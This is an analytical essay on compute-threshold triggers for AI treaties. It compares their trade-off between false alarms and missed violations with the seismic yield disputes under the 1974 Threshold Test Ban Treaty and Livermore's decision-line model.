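# False alarms and missed violations when AI treaty triggers use worst-case capability bounds

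## What a compute trigger measures and the two ways it can be wrong

A compute trigger is a rule that singles out an AI training run for official attention once the run uses more than a stated amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act contains one, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked, and several drafts of an international treaty on advanced AI depend on one. These rules use computation as a warning sign because models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable. Governments fear that sufficiently capable models could help people build biological weapons, break into critical computer systems or escape human control. They can count computation before a model exists, but they have no comparable way to measure the danger.

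Suppose a company tells a monitoring agency that it will train a model with 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The agency can test that figure against the company's chips and the length of the run. It cannot test in the same way what the model will be able to do, and the company itself will only find out for certain once training is under way. (Even the test of the computation is mostly an aspiration today. Existing rules rest on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.)

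### From computation to capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, ten thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

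Two developers can spend the same training compute and end up with very different models, because one of them has better training methods or a better model design. The efficiency multiplier expresses this difference: it is how many times less compute a developer needs for a given capability than a fixed reference method needs. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute, which here stands in for capability:

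effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The parties to a treaty will want nobody to cross some level of effective compute, which we'll call the capability line and set at 10^26 FLOP. The company's declared run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could produce a model on either side of that line, depending on the company's multiplier. If the multiplier is 3, the model reaches an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and stays below the line. If it is 8, the model reaches 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and crosses it.

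Heim and Koessler advised regulators against writing the rule in terms of effective compute, even though that would avoid the guesswork. There is no agreement on which measure of performance should define the multiplier, outsiders lack the access to calculate it, and publishing it next to the training compute could reveal how good a company's algorithms are. The last problem is familiar in arms control, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it the transparency-security trade-off, where the information that would reassure the other side is often the information most worth protecting.

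So the agency has to estimate the multiplier and divide the capability line by that estimate to get the compute trigger. With a line at 10^26 FLOP and an estimated multiplier of 4, the trigger is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The rest of the analysis depends on how the agency picks its estimate, and published figures for algorithmic efficiency support a wide range of values.

Effective compute is only a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler describe how training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that compute thresholds do not govern what happens after training, when capability can also come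 from how people use the model. An agency that leaves these gains out of its multiplier sets the trigger too high, even if no one cheats.

### Four outcomes and one trade-off

A trigger is correct when it flags a run above the capability line or leaves a run below it unflagged. Flagging a run below the line is a false alarm, and failing to flag a run above it is a missed violation. Statisticians have their own names for the two errors, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) traces to the same radar problem. A false alarm is a false positive or Type I error, and a missed violation is a false negative or Type II error.

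A developer can also escape a flag by hiding the whole training run. Catching that requires finding the chips, using satellites, inspectors and informants. The misses considered here occur when the agency has the right figure for training compute but the wrong one for efficiency.

An invented example shows how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Developers start 1,000 runs in a year: 665 use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 200 use 8 × 10^24, 100 use 1.5 × 10^25, 25 use 3 × 10^25 and 10 use 6 × 10^25. At every run size, the multiplier is 2 in 20 percent of cases, 4 in 60 percent, 8 in 15 percent and 16 in 5 percent. If the capability line is 10^26 FLOP, 60 runs cross it after their compute is multiplied, so the base rate is 6 percent.

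The agency knows the spread of multipliers but not which developer has which, so it has to choose a quantile, the point below which a stated share of a probability distribution lies. In this example, the 50 percent quantile, or median, is 4, the 90 percent quantile is 8, and the 99 percent quantile is 16. The median is a natural central estimate. The two higher values are conservative bounds, which an agency uses if it would rather overestimate a developer's efficiency than underestimate it.

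| Multiplier the agency assumes | Compute trigger (FLOP) | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (10 percent quantile) | 5 × 10^25 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 (median) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| 8 (90 percent quantile) | 1.25 × 10^25 | 50 | 85 | 10 |
| 16 (99 percent quantile) | 6.25 × 10^24 | 60 | 275 | 0 |

A trigger set at the median misses half of the dangerous runs. Moving it to the 90 percent quantile catches 20 more and adds 80 false alarms, or four for each extra catch. Moving it to the 99 percent quantile catches the last 10 and adds another 190 false alarms, or 19 for each extra catch. The number of false alarms per extra catch rises because a lower trigger covers smaller runs, where only the most efficient developers could have crossed the line and most are far below it.

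The agency has the same evidence in every row and only draws its line in a different place, so it cannot reduce both errors at once. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, made this point about nuclear arms control using what seismologists call an identification curve and engineers call a receiver operating characteristic. The curve plots the share of violations that are flagged against the share of innocent cases that are flagged. Its two ends are the policies of flagging nothing and flagging everything. In the example above, the agency catches 17 percent of dangerous runs with no false alarms, 50 percent with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, 83 percent with a rate of 9 percent, and all of them with a rate of 29 percent. The agency's expectations and its fear of each error determine where on the curve it operates, but changing the curve itself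 requires better evidence.

O'Neill complained that officials tended to quote only the chance of detecting a violation when they also needed the chance of a false alarm. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which a 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence". An agency can score 100 percent on that scale by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence. Likewise, a compute trigger that flagged every run would catch every dangerous one, so catching them all is not enough to justify a trigger.

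The base rate matters as much as the curve. At the 90 percent quantile, 50 of the 135 flags in the example are correct, or 37 percent. If dangerous runs were ten times rarer, at 6 in 1,000, and both error rates stayed the same, the agency would get about 5 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so roughly one flag in nineteen would be correct. An official who sees a flag without knowing the base rate will badly overestimate how likely it is to be correct.

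Monitoring also changes the base rate of violations, so a better detector can produce alarms that are less likely to be correct. O'Neill built a simple game in which one government decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to accuse it, and compared two hypothetical detectors. The weaker one signals guilt in 30 percent of violations and 20 percent of innocent cases, while the better one does so in 76 percent and 10 percent. Under the better detector, the probability of cheating falls from 53 percent to 12 percent. As a result, the probability that a government has cheated, given a guilty signal, falls from 63 percent to 50 percent.

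Real compute triggers would perform worse than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the table treats each run's multiplier as a separate draw, but leading developers copy one another, so an estimate that is too low for one may be too low for all. Second, a developer that intends to break a treaty will know where the trigger is, and can plan a run just below it and focus on making that run more efficient.

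### Limits on compute and limits on capability

Whether a false alarm wrongs anybody depends on what the treaty forbids. If it forbids training runs above, say, 10^25 FLOP, then a run of 2 × 10^25 is a violation by definition. The developer may show that the model is feeble, and the flag is then a false alarm in the sense used here, but the charge is still true. All the doubt about efficiency went into the drafting, when the negotiators decided where to put the number. (They can still quarrel over the count, since no standard method exists for measuring training compute and people disagree about whether to include fine-tuning.)

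The weakness of such a treaty is that a very efficient developer can cross the capability line with 9 × 10^24 FLOP without breaking any rule. This kind of "missed violation" is a gap in the law that better inspection cannot close. The parties have to lower the threshold as methods improve, and each time they reopen the argument about the multiplier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies a further problem, which is that as the threshold falls, smaller facilities become capable of a violation, and finding hidden ones eventually becomes intractable. A conservative bound brings this problem closer because it sets a lower threshold from the start.

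A treaty can instead forbid the capability and treat compute as evidence of it. A run can then be flagged without having broken any rule, which is a false alarm. If that false alarm leads to a formal charge of breaking the treaty, the charge is a false accusation. The limit of 150 kilotons that the United States and the Soviet Union set on underground nuclear tests in 1974 worked the same way, with seismic waves as the evidence. Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in the monitoring.

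AI companies are now discussing limits based on more direct measures of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Loss already reflects a developer's efficiency in that stage, so a loss-based limit would not require estimating the multiplier for it. But pretraining loss does not reflect the capability added by reinforcement learning, the second stage. The proposal also concerns voluntary commitments, and an outside agency would still need a way to check the loss that companies report.

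### What happens after a flag

The 85 false alarms at the 90 percent quantile could be a nuisance or a diplomatic disaster, depending on what the agency does next.

The mildest consequence is a closer inspection. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a search for nuclear warheads in orbit that works this way. Its first test wrongly flags one harmless satellite in a thousand, which would produce at most about ten false positives. An inspection craft then approaches each flagged satellite or examines it with a higher dose of radiation. O'Neill gives an older example, in which a treaty could provide for drilling at the site whenever seismic evidence pointed to a nuclear test. Radioactivity in the rock would settle most doubts.

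Inspecting the flagged models can ease the trade-off because it adds new evidence. Suppose inspectors can test these models directly, confirming 90 percent of the dangerous ones and clearing 95 percent of the rest. The 135 flags at the 90 percent quantile would then be narrowed to 45 dangerous runs and about 4 false alarms. The median trigger alone caught 30 dangerous runs and raised 5 false alarms. The conservative bound with inspections does better on both counts, but it requires 135 inspections and may expose secrets to the inspectors. This is the strongest argument for a conservative bound, and it depends entirely on the inspections being accurate.

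A flag can also require the developer to get the agency's approval before starting or continuing. A false alarm then delays the project by months or leads the developer to abandon it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that compute is too crude a measure for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead and should only be used to select cases for further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler give the general rule that cruder proxies should trigger lighter and less final requirements. That is sound advice for the release of a finished model, but it is harder to follow when deciding whether to start training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and forecasts of capability are unreliable.

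The most serious consequence of a flag is an accusation. Under a treaty that limits capability, an agency that made an accusation after every flag at the 90 percent quantile would be wrong in 85 of 135 cases. If it required stronger evidence before accusing anyone, it would miss more violations.

We therefore need to know how far the choice of quantile lowers the threshold, how many ordinary runs would then exceed it, and how often one party would wrongly accuse another of breaking the treaty as a result. We also need to know how repeated false alarms would affect the trust that the parties need to act on a correct alarm.

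## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, 1974 to 1990

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American monitors could not measure the yield of a Soviet test directly, so they estimated it from the size of the seismic waves they recorded thousands of kilometers away. Officials and scientists in Washington argued for the next sixteen years over how to convert wave size into yield, and the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of violations that later evidence did not support.

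The choice of 150 kilotons had little to do with seismology. A member of the Soviet delegation recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number to the two leaders, and that 100, 200 or 300 kilotons all seemed possible. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these three limits, and the highest interfered least with the American weapons program.

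Both governments promised to respect the limit from 31 March 1976, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. The delay hurt monitoring because each side had to disclose test data only on ratification. Each was then to hand over the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, which the Americans could have used to calibrate their conversion from seismic magnitude to yield. Some senators withheld their consent because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that ratification would have released data that could improve those measurements.

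### From seismic magnitude to kilotons

The conversion had two steps. Each seismic station recorded the P waves, the compressional waves that travel through the body of the Earth and arrive first. Analysts took the largest amplitude in the first few seconds, divided it by the wave's period and corrected for distance:

magnitude = log(amplitude / period) + distance correction

They averaged the results from many stations and then turned the average magnitude into a yield with a second formula:

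magnitude = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B came from past explosions of known yield. The US government kept its own values secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large explosions in Nevada that is equivalent to A = 3.96 and B = 0.8. Because the yield enters as a logarithm, adding just 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimated yield by a third.

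The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock beneath the test sites. The original formula was based on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the P-wave energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. An explosion there produces a larger magnitude than an identical one in Nevada, so the original formula overestimates its yield unless corrected.

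The United States had already seen this happen with one of its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton device, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. With Evernden and Marsh's value of B, that is a magnitude error of 0.46.

The bias correction played the same role as the efficiency multiplier in a compute trigger, and the monitors likewise had to estimate it from outside.

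### Half a correction

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American seismic monitoring network, at first used no bias correction for Soviet tests. After the limit took effect in 1976, the center began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow, which firmly rejected the charge.

In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh put the adopted correction at 0.2 magnitude units, when the evidence of the time pointed to at least 0.40. They were more critical, writing that the government had set the number by "bureaucratic fiat" and never explained it.

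Whatever the motive, the result was a conservative bound, which, as usual, led to false alarms. Because the scale is logarithmic, making only half the correction left a large error. If the right value was 0.40, the shortfall of 0.2 inflated every estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8. On average, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have been estimated at 267, and a test would have needed a yield below about 84 kilotons to be estimated under the limit.

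The largest Soviet tests had a magnitude of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect, and the maximum rose to 6.2 in the following years. Evernden and Marsh's formula gives very different yields for those magnitudes, depending on the correction applied.

| Bias correction | Yield at magnitude 5.8 (kilotons) | Yield at magnitude 6.2 (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before 1977) | 200 | 631 |
| 0.20 (adopted in 1977) | 112 | 355 |
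| 0.40 (low end of the evidence, per Evernden and Marsh) | 63 | 200 |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's preferred value for Kazakhstan) | 55 | 173 |

The 1977 correction lowered the estimated yields of the early tests to below the 150-kiloton limit. Later tests had higher seismic magnitudes, and even with the same correction, their estimated yields were more than twice the limit.

The accusations then became public. In the fall of 1980, according to the State Department's official history, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, which further chilled relations after the invasion of Afghanistan. Under President Reagan, reports to Congress regularly included the charge as a finding. The March 1987 report called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of legal obligations.

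In June 1988 a congressional committee asked William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, why the United States had called a Soviet violation likely. Burns replied that it was because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine object that Burns virtually equated uncertainty with evidence of guilt. They are right, since an imprecise measurement is a reason to be less sure of any conclusion, including that someone cheated.

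The Bush administration softened the wording in its February 1990 report. It no longer referred to likely violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit.

The halved correction seems too simple an explanation for the whole decade of accusations, though van der Vink and Paine blame it for all of them. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1988 that the government had increased the correction several times over the previous ten years, and the "likely violation" finding had remained after each increase. A better estimate was evidently not enough to make the government withdraw a public charge.

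### The case for Soviet cheating

*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed ratification, made the most careful case for the other side. Its main argument compared Soviet tests with each other, so it did not depend on the size of the bias correction. Tests at the same site send their waves through the same rock, which lets analysts compare their relative power without knowing the yield of any of them. The foundation estimated that Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. The later tests could have been legal only if the Soviets had spent almost three years testing at less than half of what the treaty allowed, which the foundation found hard to believe.

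The comparison was sound, and Evernden and Marsh's magnitudes imply an even larger increase, roughly threefold. But comparing tests with one another doesn't reveal which were near 150 kilotons, and for that the foundation relied on an assumption about Soviet behavior. The Office of Technology Assessment listed other explanations. Soviet testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the later increase might reflect a decision to move large tests there from the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. Both countries had also rushed through very large tests before the limit took effect, which makes a lull afterwards less surprising.

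The foundation also argued that the Soviet Union had a motive to exceed the limit. It was deploying missiles with warheads in the megaton range, and it seemed unlikely to do so without testing well above 150 kilotons. The rush of tests before 1976 weakens this argument too, because it gave both sides data on large warheads. Evernden and Marsh added that the Soviets would have gained no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. That reply holds only if the larger correction is right, because testing at 300 kilotons could have brought a real military gain.

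A third complaint was about the 1977 correction. The foundation believed that the Carter White House had ordered it to make Soviet violations disappear, and that the Soviets had responded by doubling their yields. It predicted that another correction would let them test at 600 kilotons. Jack Anderson's 1982 newspaper column *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban* reported that some intelligence experts suspected someone at the highest levels had leaked the secret change in method to the Kremlin, since they knew that Soviet tests had grown after it.

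The timing looked bad because the government accepted the correction only after its monitors had begun to report violations. But the scientific case was older than the treaty. The LONGSHOT error dated from 1965, and Evernden and his colleague John Filson had published evidence of the bias in 1971. If the government had adopted the full correction before the limit took effect, it would not have had to explain a change of method.

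### The case for compliance

The seismologists' best evidence came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot mantle under Nevada, so analysts can estimate a yield from them without a bias correction. Evernden and Marsh compared Rayleigh-wave and P-wave yields for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times the Rayleigh-wave yields. A correction of 0.35 made the two agree for Novaya Zemlya, as did 0.45 for Kazakhstan. The travel times of P waves, which the Soviets had published for decades in their earthquake bulletins, also gave 0.45 for Kazakhstan, with an error of 0.02.

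Intelligence about Soviet missiles offered another check. The CIA had estimated, from evidence other than seismic waves, that warheads deployed between 1973 and 1976 had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, five large Soviet tests from before the treaty took effect came out at 600 to 800 kilotons, a range that matched no known warhead. With 0.35 they came out at 400 to 500. (This assumes that the Soviets tested those warheads at full yield.)

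The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole record instead of single tests. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 could have a central estimate above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. All of them were within the scatter expected at the 90 percent confidence level if no test had exceeded the limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

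Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that five of the largest Soviet tests in their analysis averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected that small errors in the formula or unusual rock explained this, but they had not demonstrated either.

None of these people were neutral. Evernden was defending research that the government had rejected. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the study's agreement with the 1993 article is hardly independent confirmation. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had installed seismic stations around the Soviet test site, and the article argues openly for ending nuclear tests. On the other side, the Heritage Foundation wanted the United States to test above 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration opposed any further limits on testing.

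Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concluded from statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a yield limit, and that the best estimate of that limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. This finding is especially useful because Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, had little reason to help bring about a test ban. Milo Nordyke, who led its treaty verification program, reported the finding to the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 1987.

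### What a "factor of two" meant

Officials usually described seismic yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. Under the convention seismologists used by the 1980s, this meant that 95 percent of estimates for a test with a true yield of 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. More than half would fall between 118 and 190, since errors near the ends of the range are rare.

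In early 1987, Robert Barker, a senior Defense Department official, gave two Senate committees a more alarming account. He testified that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons. A senator could easily have concluded that the Soviets could test at twice the limit without much risk of detection.

The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test has less than 1 chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 kilotons or below. The chance that two such tests both look legal is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) gives the same odds for one and two tests. Estimates are as likely to err high as low, so a 300-kiloton test could also produce an estimate above 600 kilotons.

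These odds refute Barker's version, but they are too reassuring, because multiplying the chances assumes that each test has its own independent error. The Office of Technology Assessment itself explained that most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests was systematic. It came from the bias correction, where an error shifts every estimate in the same direction. If the Americans had been underestimating Soviet yields and Moscow had known it, Moscow could have exploited the error in test after test. The United States was protected after 1977 because it overestimated Soviet yields instead.

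The same uncertainty makes false alarms almost inevitable when a country tests up to the limit. Suppose the Soviets conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the Americans used the right correction. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, the Office of Technology Assessment calculated a 92 percent chance that at least one test would be measured at 225 kilotons or more.

Its remedy was to set the decision line above the treaty limit, as traffic police do. An officer does not ticket a driver whose radar reading is 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone, but a reading above 65 is hard to dispute. By that standard, the United States would have needed an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons before concluding that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty. The drawback is that a country may get away with an occasional test slightly over the limit. There are formulas for how often a given decision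 line produces false alarms and missed violations. But a decision line allows only for random error. If the correction is 0.2 too small, the estimate for an ordinary 150-kiloton test will usually be well above 190.

The United States also changed how much uncertainty it would accept. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor of two, reasoning that monitors would notice a sustained program of illegal tests and that a single undetected test would bring little military benefit. The Reagan administration called that accuracy inadequate and asked for a factor of 1.3. This was the claimed accuracy of the new method it wanted to use, and many people suspected that it had chosen the standard to fit the method.

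The gap between the two monitoring systems could look large or small depending on the confidence level chosen. For an explosion measured at 150 kilotons, an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at 95 percent confidence gives a range of 115 to 195 kilotons. A system with an uncertainty factor of two at 95 percent confidence has nearly the same range, 118 to 191 kilotons, when its uncertainty is quoted at 50 percent confidence. Comparing two monitoring systems therefore requires quoting their uncertainties at the same confidence level.

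### Allowances, calibration and measurements on site

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. The White House confirmed in Scowcroft's 1976 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the United States would design tests for yields up to the full 150 kilotons, which made a few accidental breaches likely. It also instructed the American ambassador not to commit to a maximum size for a slight breach.

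This allowance covered bombs that exploded more powerfully than planned, but not legal tests that looked too large because the monitor's formula was wrong. It was also too small to cover the alleged violations. The Heritage Foundation counted 15 tests between 1978 and early 1984 that appeared substantially above the limit, which is more than two a year.

A calibrated formula would have addressed the main problem. Once monitors know the true yields of a few explosions at a site, they can fit the formula to that site and no longer need a correction borrowed from Nevada. The Heritage Foundation objected that Moscow could report false yields, and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the exchanged figures needed independent confirmation.

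Monitors could also reduce the random error by combining estimates from several types of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, their average has a factor of K^(1/√Z). Averaging two methods that each have a factor of 2 gives a factor of 1.6, and averaging three gives 1.5. Averaging does not remove a bias that the methods share. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combined methods could reach a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large Soviet tests without calibration, and 1.3 with calibration.

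The Reagan administration preferred to measure explosions on site, with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gives an estimate of the yield. The administration claimed that these estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons.

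Supporters of CORRTEX called it a direct measurement, and some claimed that it had no bias. Lamb rejected both claims, because CORRTEX also infers the yield from the motion of rock, and analysts must know how that rock behaves. Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-meter error in the distance between the bomb and the crushed point of the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. They also describe Piledriver, an American test with a yield of 62 kilotons, for which one time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a slightly narrower one gave 60. The analysts knew which window to use from earlier tests in similar rock, which means CORRTEX needed calibration too.

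The method was also useless against secret tests, since the testing country had to invite the inspectors. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would help them stave off a complete test ban. Michael Gordon's newspaper report *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute* described criticism of the CORRTEX plan from the CIA and the Energy Department.

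In 1988 the two countries tried out the methods on each other's territory. Each conducted a nuclear test that the other could measure, with an agreed yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. According to press reports, CORRTEX put the American explosion at the Nevada site at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation by the United States, which had promoted the method as the way to catch Soviet violations. The US ambassador to the testing talks, Paul Robinson, said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismic stations had correctly measured the explosion at 140 kilotons.

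If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX's reading of 163 was about 16 percent too high, well inside the error that the administration had always claimed for the method. American officials saw at once that a reading slightly above 150 did not prove a violation when the test was their own. They also knew what the device was supposed to yield, which they did not know for most Soviet tests.

*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) cites a newspaper report that the Soviet half of the experiment, on 14 September 1988, gave hydrodynamic readings of 115 and 122 kilotons. The official figures remained classified, but the reported ones agreed with the yields that seismologists had calculated with the larger bias correction. The experiments cleared the way for ratification on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

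By then Soviet scientists had also published yields for a number of older tests. Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University who had long argued that the Soviets were complying, checked whether these figures were genuine. A formula fitted without the main Soviet figures was almost the same as one fitted with them. For two 1972 tests that the Soviets listed at 165 and 140 kilotons, Sykes calculated 154 and 138. Moscow does not seem to have falsified the data, although the Heritage Foundation had feared it would.

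With the improved formula, only five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 still had estimates above 150 kilotons, ranging from 157 to 170. Sykes judged all five consistent with compliance. Estimates for single tests could still change substantially. The new analysis put the test of 27 October 1984 at 170 kilotons, up from the 140 that Sykes and colleagues had estimated earlier. Sykes was confident of recognizing a test above about 190 kilotons as a violation, but could not rule out that the Soviets had exceeded the limit by 10 percent.

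## The Livermore model of false accusations and missed violations

Sykes's figure of 190 kilotons was a judgment about where to put the decision line. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore had already developed a way to calculate the consequences of such a choice. *A Computer Model for Analyzing Low-Yield Threshold Test Ban Treaties* (Bradford and Sokkappa, 1990) describes a program that calculated how often a given line would lead the United States to accuse the Soviet Union falsely and how often it would miss a real violation. The two governments had agreed in 1987 to negotiate in stages toward an end to all nuclear testing, and American officials wanted to know how far the yield limit could fall before they could no longer monitor it.

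The model has four main quantities. T is the treaty limit. SV is the smallest significant violation, the lowest yield of illegal testing that would harm American security if the United States kept to the limit. DL is the decision line, and F is the uncertainty factor at 95 percent confidence.

Tests between T and SV are illegal, but the model does not count them as missed violations when monitors fail to challenge them. For example, if the limit T is 150 kilotons and SV is 300, an unchallenged 200-kiloton test does not count as an error.

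### The two formulas

The model assumes that yield estimates follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the true yield. About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center, which gives the standard deviation s:

s = ln F / 1.96

Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A test exactly at the limit then has a probability of Φ(ln(DL/T)/s) of producing an estimate below the decision line. If a country conducts n such tests and their errors are independent, the probability that every estimate stays below the line is that number to the power n. In all other cases the country faces a false accusation:

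P(false accusation) = 1 − [Φ(ln(DL/T)/s)]^n

A violator escapes if all x of its tests at SV produce estimates below the line:

P(missed violation) = [Φ(ln(DL/SV)/s)]^x

Suppose the limit is 150 kilotons, one test at 300 kilotons is a significant violation, and F is 2. Then s is 0.354. Monitors who accuse whenever an estimate exceeds the limit will miss only 2.5 percent of 300-kiloton tests, but they will also accuse after half of all tests at 150 kilotons. To reduce that false accusation rate to 5 percent, they have to raise the threshold for accusation by 1.645 standard deviations, to 150 × e^(1.645 × 0.354), or 268 kilotons. They will then miss 38 percent of 300-kiloton tests.

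The 5 percent chance of a false accusation applies to a single test. If a country conducts ten tests at the limit, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one estimate will exceed 268 kilotons. To keep the chance of a false accusation at 5 percent for the whole series, monitors have to raise the line from 268 to 372 kilotons, well above the violation they are trying to catch. A single 300-kiloton test then goes undetected 73 percent of the time.

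Risk builds up in this way only for tests near the limit. A 75-kiloton test has about 1 chance in 6,000 of producing an estimate above 268 kilotons. A country can therefore protect itself against false accusations by staying far below the limit, but doing so means giving up much of what the treaty allows.

More accurate measurements reduce the errors without such a sacrifice, as the formulas show for three values of F.

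| Uncertainty factor F | Compliant tests at 150 kilotons | Decision line (kilotons) | Chance of a false accusation | Chance of missing one 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 150 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 268 | 5% | 38% |
| 2 | 10 | 372 | 5% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 211 | 5% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 255 | 5% | 22% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 187 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 212 | 5% | 0.5% |

While F stays at 2, moving the line reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing F to 1.3 lets monitors lower the line from 268 to 187 at the same risk of a false accusation, and they then miss only about 1 violation in 5,000.

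### Why lower limits are harder to monitor

F tends to grow as explosions get smaller. Garbin (1989), in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, measured this by applying seismic formulas to 253 American tests in Nevada with known yields. Garbin treated the whole test site as a single geological region to imitate what monitors would know about a foreign site. The typical error (one standard deviation) was a factor of 1.21 for tests of 80 to 250 kilotons, 1.38 for tests of 10 to 50 kilotons, and 1.66 for tests below 20 kilotons. These errors correspond to F values of about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.7 under the 95 percent convention.

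Much of the extra scatter comes from the rock. Engineers bury small devices at shallow depths, usually above the water table, where a variable share of the explosion's energy goes into crushing dry rock and closing its pores.

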